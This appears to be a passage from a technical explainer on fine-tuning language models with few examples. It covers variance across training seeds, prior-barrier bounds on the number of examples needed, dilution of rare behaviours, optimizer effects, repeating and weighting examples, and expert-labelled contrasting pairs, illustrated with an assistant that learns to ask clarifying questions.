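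Short training may also explain part of the RoBERTa result. With 500 examples, 13 of 59 runs failed, and with 2,000 examples, 12 did. But every run made only 120 updates with eight examples each, so a model given 2,000 examples saw at most 960 of them. In the same study, Mistral-7B's failure rate fell from 21% to 2% with the same number of examples when the researchers trained it for longer at a lower learning rate. They also changed the prompt and the size and placement of the LoRA matrices, so the improvement can't be attributed to longer training alone.

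The loss function can also affect how much results vary between seeds. Sumit, Ul Haque and Sadeque (2026), in *Below the Noise Floor*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 515 examples to choose the right software function for a request. With the standard loss, six seeds gave a mean accuracy of 82.6%, and none fell below 55%. When the researchers added a term that rewarded agreement with a larger model's predictions, five seeds scored 31.5%, 48.7%, 62.2%, 81.1% and 82.0%. Someone who ran only one seed could have concluded that the added term made little difference or that it cut accuracy by more than half.

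### What a few runs can show

If 30% of runs fail to acquire a behaviour, there is still a 34% chance (0.7³) that three runs out of three will acquire it. The last column of the table uses the earlier arithmetic for test cases, applied to training runs. After N runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.1^(1/N) at 90% confidence.

| Runs, all successful | Chance of this if 70% of runs succeed | Failure rate could still be as high as |
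|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% |
| 3 | 34% | 54% |
| 5 | 17% | 37% |
| 10 | 3% | 21% |
| 22 | 0.04% | 10% |
| 59 | Practically zero | 4% |

More test inputs don't change this, since they still measure only one trained model.

Comparing dataset sizes is harder still. Suppose a model learns a behaviour in 40% of runs with 50 examples and 70% of runs with 100. With one run at each size, the larger dataset will appear better only 42% of the time. Both runs will succeed or both will fail 46% of the time, and the smaller dataset will appear better the other 12%.

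Variation between seeds can also look like an improvement from more data. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), an error score with one seed fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training data grew from 2,000 to 3,000 examples. The average for three new seeds stayed at about 0.040 over the same range.

Confirming a small improvement takes many runs, and halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates that it would take about 11 seeds per method to confirm a difference of 6.3 percentage points, and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points.

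### How to report results across seeds

A useful report gives the score of every run, including discarded ones, and the number that met a standard chosen in advance. For the clarification assistant, the standard might be a success rate of at least 90% and a false-trigger rate of at most 0.1%. If 7 of 10 runs with 100 examples met it, the report would give that count and the average rates for those seven and the other three separately. The 95% Wilson interval for 7 out of 10 is 40% to 89%, so ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often a run would meet the standard.

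Means and standard deviations can't replace this count. Choi and colleagues tested 36 combinations of model and dataset size, with 59 runs each. The mean score was at least 70% in 27 combinations, but in 15 of those, more than a tenth of the runs scored below 70%. Developers rarely publish such counts. The researchers sampled 198 descriptions of fine-tuned models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Three included results from more than one run, and none included a failure rate.

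Researchers should also report what changed between runs. Reusing the same examples shows how reliably that dataset works, while drawing new examples for each run shows how reliably a dataset of that size works. The second is closer to what someone planning to collect 100 examples wants to know.

A high failure rate matters more to developers who train often. Someone who needs a single model can train several, choose the best on one set of test cases and confirm the choice on another. If only 30% of runs succeed, three attempts have a 66% chance of producing at least one good model. But a company that retrains its assistant every week, or trains a separate one for each customer, will have repeated failures and must test every new model before using it.

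## Why are rare behaviours harder to learn than common ones?

Retraining with another seed helps only when there are nearly enough examples, and how many are enough depends on the behaviour. If the pretrained model strongly favours a different response, it needs more evidence from the examples to learn the target response. If the fine-tuning data contain few examples of the behaviour, common examples dominate the weight updates, and training may end before the model has learned the rare ones. The second problem often requires more training rather than more examples, while the first may require both.

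### When the pretrained model favours another response

Wang and colleagues use their prior barrier, B, to derive a number of examples sufficient to learn a behaviour. B is the log of the ratio between the pretrained model's support for the strongest competing pattern and its support for the target. They treat fine-tuning as Bayesian updating, in which a learner starts with some support for every pattern and shifts it towards the patterns that make the training responses most probable.

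With only one competitor, the calculation is short. Suppose the target is "ask when the request is ambiguous" and the competitor is "always answer at once". Each training example changes the log odds in favour of the target by

log [P(response | target) / P(response | competitor)]

If each example raises the log odds of the target over the competitor by ε on average, the log odds after n examples are about nε − B, where −B is their starting value. With B = 10, the competitor starts out about 22,000 times as probable as the target. If ε is 0.5, the two are equally probable after 20 examples, and after 26 the competitor has about 5% of their combined probability.

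The full theorem covers all competing patterns at once. Here ε is the average evidence against whichever competitor is hardest to tell apart from the target, and δ is the fraction of support that may remain on competitors at the end. The proof has four steps:

1. On average, n examples favour the target over any competitor by at least nε. The proof relies on only a quarter of that, to allow for unlucky samples and for competitors it doesn't check individually. Relative to the target's own support, the competitors' combined support is then at most e^(B − nε/4).
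2. Patterns very close to the target count as successes. Let m be the pretrained support in this neighbourhood, relative to the support for the target itself. These patterns may fit the examples slightly worse than the target, by at most nε/8, so their combined support is at least m × e^(−nε/8).
3. Dividing the first quantity by the second shows that competitors hold at most (1/m) × e^(B − nε/8) of the total support.
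4. Requiring this to be no more than δ, and taking logarithms, gives

n ≥ (8/ε) × (B + log(1/(mδ)))

If no competitor starts with an advantage, B drops out of the formula. The table shows the results for m = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The middle column uses the earlier example of a competitor with 300 times the target's support.

| Evidence per example (ε) | No barrier | B = 5.7 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
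| 0.5 | 85 | 176 | 245 |
| 0.1 | 424 | 880 | 1,224 |

Because B is a logarithm, the number of examples needed rises slowly as the behaviour becomes rarer under the pretrained model. Making the target a hundred times less favoured adds 4.6 to B, or about 74 examples when ε is 0.5. Weak evidence has a larger effect, because reducing ε to a fifth of its value multiplies the total number of examples by five.

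How much evidence an example provides depends on which patterns it rules out. A clear request with a direct answer gives no evidence against "always answer at once", because both patterns predict the same reply. If 1% of examples are ambiguous requests that each provide 0.5 units of evidence, the average is 0.005 units per example. With B = 10, the formula requires about 24,500 examples, of which about 245 must be ambiguous, the same number as before. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that the count matters much more than the share.

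Sometimes no number of examples is enough. If every ambiguous request in the data is short and every clear one is long, the rule "ask when the request is short" predicts the same replies as the target rule, "ask when the request is ambiguous", so ε, the share of examples on which the two rules differ, is zero.

### A second condition, and what the formula leaves out

The theorem also sets a separate minimum, which ensures that the sample is unlikely to be misleading:

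n ≥ (8M²/ε²) × log(N/η)

M is the most that a single example can favour one pattern over another, N is the number of small regions needed to cover all the competitors, and η is the accepted risk of a misleading sample. The guarantee requires the larger of the two minimums.

Wang and colleagues don't work through this condition with numbers, but it can easily require more examples than the barrier does. With M = 1, N = 100 and η = 0.05, it requires about 243 examples when ε is 0.5 and about 6,080 when ε is 0.1. When ε is 0.1, the guarantee requires about 6,080 examples whether B is 0 or 10. An M of 1 is also low. If the target gives the first token of a question a probability of 40% and the competitor gives it 1%, that token alone contributes 3.7.

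The theorem gives a number of examples that is sufficient under its assumptions, not the minimum. The calculation with one competitor gave about 26 examples, while the general formula gives 245 for the same B and ε, and much of that difference is safety margin.

A real model might also need more examples than the formula predicts. The proof assumes that every training response comes from the target pattern, with no labelling mistakes, and that examples are independent, so repeating one adds nothing new. It describes an ideal Bayesian learner and does not account for the learning rate, the order of examples or the number of epochs.

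The dependence on B doesn't require a Bayesian learner, though. Suppose a single score z determines the probability p that a reply to an ambiguous request begins with a question:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Each exposure to a clarifying question raises the score z in proportion to 1 − p, which is close to 1 while p is small, so z rises at an almost constant rate. If the first exposure raises z by 0.1, moving p from 0.3% to 50% takes about 68 exposures. Starting from 0.003% takes about 114, so a behaviour that starts out a hundred times less likely needs less than twice as many. This is only a sketch, because real weights affect many scores at once, but it gives the same pattern as the Bayesian formula.

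### Evidence that pretraining changes the number needed

Few experiments have tested this directly. *Nothing from Something* (2026) trained GPT-2-sized models on about 10,000 problems and varied how many contained the number zero, from 1 to 1,024. A model pretrained on web text scored above 60% on new problems with zero when 64 of the training problems contained it, and above 90% on average when 1,024 did. A model of the same size with no pretraining improved more slowly.

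Pretraining therefore changed how many examples the model needed. But the comparison is between some pretraining and none, so the pretrained model may have been better at learning in general. Testing the prior barrier would require comparing two behaviours of similar complexity, one of which the pretrained model strongly disfavours.

Xue and colleagues identified training questions on which the original model was confident in a wrong answer. Across four models and four sets of questions, these made up 9% to 15% of the data. Further pretraining on relevant documents reduced that proportion by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and accuracy after fine-tuning rose by 1.6 to 2.8 points. The documents may also have helped in other ways, so the gain might not come entirely from weakening the wrong answers.

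A model's initial preferences can also persist through training. *PriFT* (2026) examines a kind of fine-tuning in which the model's current predictions determine how much each token counts. Tokens that the pretrained model strongly favoured became almost certain, while tokens it ranked low stayed unlikely. The weighting amplified these initial preferences, so ordinary fine-tuning may not have the same effect.

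Wang and colleagues' experiments test the theory only loosely, because they didn't measure how many examples each behaviour needed, the quantity the formula describes. Instead, they estimated barriers from similarities between the model's internal representations of right and wrong responses, then used the estimates to choose training data. This raised average scores by 0.3 to 0.6 points over dividing the data equally among five abilities.

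### When common examples dominate the updates

If 1% of the training examples show a behaviour, about 72% of batches of 32 contain no examples of it (0.99³²). Most of the other batches contain one, alongside 31 examples of something else.

The common examples do more than take up space. Imagine that the assistant can't yet tell ambiguous requests from clear ones, so it has a single probability p of asking a question. Each ambiguous example pushes its score z up in proportion to 1 − p, and each clear example pushes it down in proportion to p. With 1% ambiguous requests, the two balance when

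0.01 × (1 − p) = 0.99 × p

which gives p = 1%. Training therefore first pulls the assistant towards asking on 1% of all requests. Even if it began by asking half the time, the clear examples would soon bring the rate down.

From there, it can improve only by learning which requests are ambiguous, which lowers the average loss only slightly. At p = 1%, the decision whether to ask contributes about 0.056 per request to the loss, so perfect judgement could reduce the average by at most 0.056. If half of the requests were ambiguous, the possible reduction would be 0.69, about 12 times as much.

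*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a similar problem in pretraining. The expected update for a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears, so rare facts produce infrequent, noisy updates that later updates often overwrite. A model can also lower its loss by giving a common answer where the correct one is rare. The survey mainly covers facts, but fine-tuned behaviours can be overwritten too. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, training on a hundred English answers largely removed the German response.

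### Does dilution mean that more examples are needed?

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, use a simple model to show how dilution slows training. Each class of response has its own weight w, which should reach zero, and the loss for the class is w²/2. Training minimises the average of these losses, weighted by how common each class is. With learning rate α and class frequency π, one step of gradient descent changes the weight to

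(1 − απ) × w

At a learning rate of 1, the remaining error on a class that makes up half the data halves at every step. The error on a class that makes up 1% of the data falls by only 1% per step, so it takes 69 steps to halve. A much higher learning rate would reduce the rare class's error faster but make training unstable for the common one.

Kunstner and colleagues also prove that in a simple classifier, the loss for a class falls roughly as 1/(πt), where π is the class's share of the training data and t is the length of training. A class that is 50 times rarer therefore takes 50 times as long to reach the same loss.

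This sounds like a reason to collect more examples whenever a dataset grows, but usually it isn't. The frequency π is the count divided by the size of the dataset, and an epoch over a larger dataset takes proportionally more steps. Multiplying the two gives

π × number of steps = count × epochs / batch size

and the size of the dataset cancels out. With 100 clarifying questions, three epochs and batches of 32, the result is 9.4 whether the dataset contains 10,000 examples or 100,000. Adding ordinary examples makes each update less useful for the rare behaviour, but there are more updates.

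Dilution makes a behaviour harder to learn if the dataset grows while the number of training steps stays the same. It may also do so if the other examples overwrite or contradict the behaviour, or take up limited model capacity needed to learn it. Otherwise, this calculation supports the earlier finding that learning a simple behaviour depends mostly on the number of examples of it.

For a fixed number of epochs, larger batches mean fewer updates, so the simple model predicts slower learning unless the learning rate rises to compensate.

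### Why Adam is better at learning rare classes

Plain gradient descent uses one learning rate for every weight. Adam divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients. This gives relatively larger steps to weights that usually receive small gradients, including those that matter mainly for rare classes.

Sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam, uses only the direction of the gradient, not its size. In the simple model above, π changes the size of the gradient but not its direction, so the model learns rare and common classes at the same speed. Kunstner and colleagues prove the same result for their simple classifier. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) extends the theory to a simplified language model in which raising the probability of one token lowers the others, as it does in real models.

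Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and grouped tokens by frequency. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam improved on every group.

In another experiment, the researchers added barcodes to images of handwritten digits to create about 10,000 new classes with five images each. These made up half of the expanded dataset. The other half belonged to the ten original classes, with about 5,000 images in each. Gradient descent learned the original digits but almost none of the new classes, whereas Adam made progress on both.

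Every update in this experiment used the whole dataset, so batches without rare examples could not have caused the failure. The small contribution of clarifying questions to the average update may therefore matter more than their absence from 72% of batches.

These results don't transfer directly to a single rare behaviour. The rare classes in the image experiment made up half of the data, while a developer's rare behaviour may make up 1%. Kunstner and colleagues also studied mainly how well models fitted their training data, not how they handled new inputs. They note that imbalance doesn't always slow gradient descent, because a model can learn rare examples quickly if they have very little in common with the others. A behaviour with a distinctive trigger phrase may come close to that case, but one that depends on spotting ambiguous requests that look like clear ones does not.

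Batch size also affects how much worse gradient descent does than Adam on rare tokens. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, trained a model with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens. With batches of 1,024 sequences, gradient descent did worse than Adam on all tokens, and the gap was largest for rare ones. With batches of 64, well-tuned gradient descent roughly matched Adam, and the gap was no larger for rare tokens.

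The smaller batches allowed 16 times as many updates on the same amount of text, which may partly explain the result. Even with large batches, gradient descent improved substantially when the researchers trained for more steps. They conclude that class imbalance alone can't explain when Adam has an advantage.

### Adam can also underestimate rare responses

Most developers fine-tune with Adam or a similar optimizer, so the slowness of plain gradient descent rarely affects them. But Adam has its own problem, which *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) analyses for individual tokens.

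When a rare token is the correct answer, it produces a large gradient that should raise its probability. But Adam divides each update by a running measure of gradient size, which the large gradient immediately increases, so the upward step is smaller. The measure shrinks again during the long gap before the token reappears, so the small steps that lower its probability become relatively larger. The token's probability therefore settles below its true frequency.

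For a simplified form of Adam and a rare token that appears at regular intervals, Kar finds that

final probability / true frequency ≈ κ / [2 × (e^(κ/2) − 1)]

where κ = (1 − β₂) / (frequency × batch size). The setting β₂ controls how long Adam remembers past gradients, about 20 updates at 0.95 and about 1,000 at 0.999. The learning rate changes how quickly the probability settles but not where.

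Suppose the first token of each reply counts as one observation and each batch contains 32 replies. With β₂ = 0.95, an opening that should occur in 0.1% of replies would settle at about two thirds of that frequency, and one that should occur in 0.01% would settle at less than a hundredth of its true frequency. With β₂ = 0.999, a common default, they would settle at 99% and 92% of their true frequencies. For an opening that should occur in 1% of replies, the shortfall would be small at either setting.

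Kar also trained a small language model on artificial text using Adam. With β₂ = 0.95, the model gave the rarest tokens a typical probability of about 7% of their true frequency, compared with about 94% at β₂ = 0.999. Tokens appeared at random in this text, which makes the effect stronger than the formula predicts.

We don't yet know whether the effect is noticeable in large language models. The small model was trained for 20,000 steps, while many fine-tuning runs last only a few hundred and may end long before the probabilities settle. The setting is worth checking when the behaviour is very rare and the batches are small, but it probably doesn't explain most failures.

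### When training ends before the model has learned everything

Developers often stop training when the average loss on held-out examples begins to rise, which can be too early for a rare behaviour. If further training raises the loss by 0.04 on common examples and lowers it by 2 on the 1% that show the rare behaviour, the average rises by about 0.02. Xue and colleagues use a rule that stops training when the average loss rises by more than 0.01, so it would end this run while the rare behaviour was improving rapidly.

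The figure of 15.3% for training examples left unlearned depends on the test used to detect them. This was a multiple-choice test that placed the original response beside several plausible but wrong ones. An example counted as unlearned if all five of the model's answers were wrong.

The model wasn't trained to choose responses from a list, so it might fail to recognise a response it can write, or recognise one it can't write. The difficulty of the test also depends on how plausible the wrong options are. A more direct test would give the model the original prompts and check the responses it writes.

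The rule can also miss examples that the model hasn't learned. With four options, a model that guessed independently each time would get all five tries wrong on only 24% of examples (0.75⁵), and the other 76% would count as learned. The 15.3% figure could therefore be too high or too low.

Xue and colleagues studied the 1,000 most persistent failures to find out why those examples remained unlearned, and tried a remedy for each of the five causes. The table shows their classification and the results.

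| Cause | Proportion | Sign of the cause | Result of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing background knowledge | 18.7% | The original model repeatedly fails on the underlying facts | On medical questions, coverage of the gaps rose from 65% to 82% |
| Conflict with pretraining | 13.2% | The original model is confident in a wrong answer | Accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.8 points |
| Contradictory training data | 14.1% | Similar inputs have incompatible answers | Accuracy rose by 2.5 to 2.9 points |
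| Overwriting by later examples | 17.4% | Results are worse for examples seen early in training | Accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.5 points |
| Too little training | 14.6% | Results on held-out examples are still improving | Accuracy rose by 1.8 to 1.9 points |

The proportions add up to 78%, so about a fifth of the failures seem to have no assigned cause. Missing knowledge and conflicts with pretraining together account for more failures than too little training does. If the same proportions held for all unlearned examples, only about 2% of the training data would be unlearned because of too little training.

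Longer training did little to fill gaps in the model's knowledge. On medical questions, increasing the number of epochs from 2 to 10 raised coverage of those gaps only from 65.3% to 66.8%. Repeating an answer doesn't teach the model the background knowledge that the answer depends on.

The clearest evidence for overwriting comes from a summarisation test. Summaries for the first tenth of the training data scored 0.41 for overlap with the reference summaries, and those for the last tenth scored 0.61. Shuffling the data and repeating examples the model was forgetting raised the first score to 0.53 and barely changed the second. Many training programs already shuffle their data, so overwriting should affect them less.

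The improvements don't prove that the classification is right. Repeating forgotten examples, for instance, protects what the model learned earlier but also gives it more training, so either effect could explain the improvement. The experiments on too little training show that the length of training matters. But they used large, standard datasets of news articles, film reviews and pairs of sentences or questions, so they are weak evidence about a behaviour with only 100 examples.

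### How to find the cause of a failed run

Suppose an assistant trained on 100 clarifying questions among 10,000 examples still almost never asks for clarification. A developer could start by comparing how likely the original and fine-tuned models are to begin a reply with a question. If the probability has risen from 1% to 30%, the model has learned something, even if it always gives the more likely direct answer. Some sampling methods also discard unlikely tokens, and Badhe and colleagues point out that this can hide rare knowledge the model has.

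The developer needs to plot the loss on the 100 clarifying questions separately, because these examples barely affect the average loss. If that loss was still falling when training stopped, the simplest test is to continue the run. A falling learning rate can make the curve look flat, so the developer may have to raise the rate again.

The developer could then test whether the ordinary examples make the behaviour harder to learn by training a new copy with fewer of them. The training set would contain the same 100 clarifying questions but 900 ordinary examples instead of 9,900, and the learning rate and the number of exposures to each question would stay the same.

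| Likely cause | Before fine-tuning | Loss on the 100 examples | With fewer ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pretrained preference | A question is very unlikely | Starts high and falls slowly | Little improvement |
| Interference from common examples | Any probability | Falls, then rises again, or stays high | Clear improvement |
| Training too short | Any probability | Still falling at the end | Little improvement |

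The patterns in the table follow from the mechanisms, but no published experiment has tested the table as a whole. If a model learns the rare behaviour better with fewer ordinary examples, the cause might be less dilution, or it might be that some of the removed examples contradicted the behaviour by answering ambiguous requests directly. Removing only those contradictory examples would distinguish the two explanations. Near the minimum number of examples, each comparison also needs several training runs with different random seeds.

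A strong pretrained preference can be hard to distinguish from too little training, since the preference may be why the usual amount of training is too short. Checking whether longer training improves results on new requests is more useful for deciding what to do next. If longer training helps only on the original 100 requests, the assistant probably needs more varied examples.

To check for missing knowledge, the developer can show the original model a few worked examples in the prompt and ask it whether other requests are ambiguous. If it can't tell, it may have trouble recognising ambiguity rather than asking questions, and training it to ask more often may only raise the false-trigger rate.

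## What raises accuracy when examples are few?

The best-tested way to raise accuracy with few examples is to put some of them in the prompt, both during fine-tuning and afterwards. With 30 examples per task, this raised one model's average accuracy from 63% to 72%. Repeating the examples can help even more if the model hasn't yet learned the form of the response. A few hundred expert labels on hard cases can also beat 100,000 cheaper ones. Giving rare examples extra weight mainly speeds up early training. All of these methods have drawbacks, and some make a model worse at other things, so a developer has to test for more than the success rate.

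### Repeating the examples

A developer with only 100 examples can choose how many times to train on them. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied this choice with long reasoning traces, worked solutions that can run to thousands of tokens. They gave every run 51,200 weight updates, each on one example, and varied the number of different examples. The table shows average accuracy on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

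| Examples | Epochs | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-4B | Training tokens Olmo3-7B predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17% | 8% | 76% |
| 6,400 | 8 | 37% | 29% | 92% |
| 1,600 | 32 | 39% | 23% | 100% |
| 400 | 128 | 38% | 12% | 100% |

Accuracy stopped improving at about the point where the model could predict nearly every token of its training examples, and the researchers suggest stopping training there. The smaller Qwen model reached that point sooner, and further repetition made it much worse.

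Much of the improvement came from learning to finish answers within the length limit. On the science questions, Olmo3-7B finished only 31% of its answers after one epoch on 51,200 examples, but 99% after 16 epochs on 3,200. Among the finished answers, 43% were right after one epoch and 41% after 16, though the 43% could be inflated if the model that rarely finished did so mainly on easier questions. Training on traces that ended in a wrong answer also worked about as well as training on traces that ended in a right one, which suggests that the examples didn't mainly teach correct reasoning.

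O'Neill and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their commercial tasks, validation loss (the loss on held-out examples) began to rise after about two epochs, and by the eighth it had risen by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. When they used 10,000 different examples instead of repeating 5,000, with the same total number of exposures, validation loss was lower in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average.

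Much of the disagreement comes from using different measures. Kopiczko and colleagues also saw validation loss rise, but accuracy rose with it. In the commercial tasks, judged output quality held steady or improved up to the eighth epoch while the loss climbed. A model that has memorised its examples becomes very confident in their wording, so its loss rises when a new reference answer uses different words, even if the model does the right thing. O'Neill and colleagues showed that fresh examples lower the loss, but for that comparison they scored quality on only 50 test cases, too few to show whether the output also improved.

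The tasks also differed. Kopiczko and colleagues started from models with no instruction training, which had to learn both to reason at length and to stop. The 8-billion-parameter models in the commercial study already followed instructions well, so they probably had less to gain from seeing the same format again.

The two studies also differed in what they held constant. Kopiczko and colleagues fixed the amount of training, so more repetition meant fewer examples, whereas O'Neill and colleagues, in their main experiment, kept the same 5,000 examples and trained for longer. Someone with only 100 examples has no new ones to use in place of repeats, and one epoch in batches of 32 gives only three or four updates. It then makes sense to train past two epochs, even if validation loss rises, as long as the success rate on new requests is still improving. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) cites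 a rule of thumb that repetition brings little benefit beyond about four epochs, but the rule comes from pretraining, where the aim is to predict text in general.

### When repeated examples don't last

Repeating examples can do harm that appears only after the next round of training. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, using 140 updates of 32 examples in every run. Sheikh then trained each model further on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved at each stage.

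| Training solutions | After mathematics training | After one epoch of instructions | After 20 updates at triple the learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 579, each seen about eight times | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% |
| 4,480, each seen once | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| The same 579 problems, with a new solution at each visit | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% |

The third row shows that the damage came from repeating the same text, not from having few problems. Every repeat of the harsher test showed a loss, ranging from 13 to 61 points. A model that had seen each solution only about three times lost almost nothing on that test.

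Five updates on a total of 160 new mathematics solutions restored almost all the lost accuracy. Mixing original solutions into the later training, at 6.25% of each batch, prevented the loss in a gentler version of the test. A developer who plans a second round of fine-tuning could therefore keep the rare examples and mix a few into the new training data.

The original model could already solve 94.7% of these problems, so this experiment tests whether a model keeps an ability rather than whether it acquires one. Sheikh also tried a synthetic skill that the model could not perform within a fixed length. The main drawback of repetition in that case was that the model learned less, which is a reason to prefer new examples to repeats when a behaviour is new to the model.

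### Copying or weighting the rare examples

Extra epochs repeat the whole dataset, so the rare examples keep the same share of it. Upsampling adds copies of only the rare examples, while reweighting multiplies their loss by a chosen factor. Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples are clarifying questions. If g_r is the average gradient on those and g_c the average on the rest, an ordinary update follows, on average,

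0.01 × g_r + 0.99 × g_c

Including each clarifying question ten times, or multiplying its loss by ten, changes this to

0.10 × g_r + 0.99 × g_c

apart from an overall scale. The two methods are therefore equivalent on average, but they spread the effect differently over the updates. With batches of 32, copying cuts the proportion of batches without a clarifying question from 72% to about 5%. Weighting leaves it at 72% and makes the gradient from each clarifying question ten times as large. Adam partly cancels such spikes, and many training programs also cap the gradient. Copying should therefore work better with small batches, although it also gives the model ten times as many chances to memorise each example.

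Both methods can cause false triggers. Consider again an assistant that can't yet tell ambiguous requests from clear ones and has a single probability p of asking. With a weight of w on the clarifying questions, the upward and downward pushes balance when

0.01 × w × (1 − p) = 0.99 × p

A weight of 10 raises p from 1% to 9%, and a weight of 99 raises it to 50%. The problem shrinks as the assistant learns to recognise ambiguity, but it remains for borderline requests. If experts would ask about a certain kind of request 10% of the time, an assistant trained with a weight of 10 learns to ask 53% of the time.

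The effect of weighting examples can also fade during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often a network answered "dog", but after many epochs they had no clear relation to its answers. The same happened when they fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases.

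The explanation starts from the margin m, the log odds that the model gives to the correct response. Once the model gets an example right with some confidence, the loss is roughly e^(−m). A weight of w changes this to

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

so a weight of 10 has the same effect as lowering the margin by 2.3. That matters when margins are around 1 or 2. But a model that gets every training example right can always reduce its loss further by increasing all the margins, and next to a margin of 50, a difference of 2.3 hardly counts.

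For simple linear classifiers, earlier theorists proved that the boundary between the classes approaches the one farthest from the nearest examples on either side. That boundary's position depends on where those examples are, not on their weights or how many copies there are. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, extended the theory to deep networks, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) describes a replication of the fading effect in small models. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large network weights and so limits the margins, preserved some of the effect of weighting examples, but dropout did not.

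Example weights probably still matter when fine-tuning ends after two or three epochs. They may have very little effect after 32 epochs, when a model can predict every training token. This is not necessarily a problem, because weighting is often meant only to make sure the model learns the rare examples before training stops.

### Ordinary examples and generated variants

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested how much ordinary data should accompany a handful of rare examples. They used activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity to detect something such as spam or dishonesty. Training a probe leaves the language model unchanged, so the results are only a hint about fine-tuning.

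With 1 to 10 spam emails as positive examples, the best probes caught about 9 percentage points more spam, at a false-positive rate of 1%, when trained with 1,750 ordinary emails than when trained with equal numbers of spam and ordinary emails. With 50 to 150 positives, the benefit fell to 1.5 points. The probes trained with more ordinary examples caught slightly fewer spam text messages, which were missing from the training data.

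For these probes, weighting the loss worked better than sampling positive examples more often. This doesn't contradict the argument for copying, because the linear probes were trained on all the data at once, so there were no small batches that could lack a positive example.

The researchers also had GPT-4o mini write new spam from the real examples. Doubling the number of spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, and the best probes caught 10 percentage points more spam at the same false-positive rate. Increasing the number tenfold or twentyfold made results worse, especially when there were very few real examples. Some of the generated emails were nearly identical, and Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes had begun to detect the generator's style.

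A fine-tuned assistant could make the same mistake. If a language model writes all the ambiguous requests and real users write all the clear ones, the assistant may learn to ask whenever a request sounds machine-written. Generating some of the clear requests in the same way would remove that clue.

Variants of an example can change the request or the response, and the two kinds help in different ways. Sheikh's new solutions to old problems protected an ability from later training but did not raise accuracy at first. An assistant that asks only about missing years needs examples with new kinds of request, not fifty rewordings of "Which year do you mean?"

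### Expert labels on hard cases

Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a method that Google uses to recognise harmful or misleading advertisements. Fewer than 1% of the advertisements in its traffic are clickbait, so a random sample would waste most of an expert's time. The method finds the informative cases in four steps:

1. A language model labels a large collection of advertisements as clickbait or harmless.
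2. A program groups similar advertisements within each label and looks for places where the groups overlap.
3. In each overlap, it picks pairs of very similar advertisements with opposite labels and sends them to experts.
4. Google uses some of the experts' labels to fine-tune the model and the rest to test it, then repeats the process with the improved model.

The researchers compared 250 to 450 of these expert labels with about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, to measure how well each model agreed with experts. For a model with 3.25 billion parameters, the expert labels raised kappa from 0.36 to 0.56 on an easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on a harder one. A model with 1.8 billion parameters did about equally well with either dataset.

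The reduction in data is smaller for the rare class alone, at roughly 30 to 50 times. About 5% of the crowd-labelled examples were positive (5,000), compared with about 40% of the expert-labelled ones (100 to 180).

The experiment changed the choice of cases, the quality of the labels and the balance between classes all at once. The crowd workers' labels agreed with the experts' at only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one, so better labels alone might explain much of the gain. A set of randomly chosen advertisements with expert labels would have helped separate these effects. The test cases also seem to have come from the same selection of hard pairs as the training cases, which would favour the model trained on such pairs. The method also needs a large collection of unlabelled cases to search, which someone teaching an entirely new behaviour may not have.

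### Examples that show when not to act

The pairs in Google's method are one form of contrasting example. A good pair for the clarification assistant would use the question "What were net sales?" twice. The assistant should ask which year the user means when two years of accounts are on the screen, and answer when there is only one.

A simple model shows why such a pair helps. Let x be a list of numbers that describes a request, and let the score for asking be the sum of those numbers multiplied by adjustable weights. An ambiguous request x₁ changes the weights in proportion to (1 − p₁) × x₁, and a clear request x₂ changes them in proportion to −p₂ × x₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the current probabilities of asking. When both are about one half, the combined change is

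½ × (x₁ − x₂)

Everything the two requests share cancels out, including that both are about sales, leaving only the difference in the number of years. Training on the ambiguous request alone would also have increased the weight on "a question about sales", so the assistant might have learned to ask about every sales question.

Clarke and colleagues' experiment with lists of numbers is the strongest evidence that contrast can determine whether a model learns the right cue, but it doesn't show how many pairs are enough for an ordinary behaviour. Contrasting examples are easy to write when a developer can turn an ambiguous request into a clear one by adding the missing detail. They should reduce false triggers more than examples of requests that are obviously clear.

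### Selection by prior barrier

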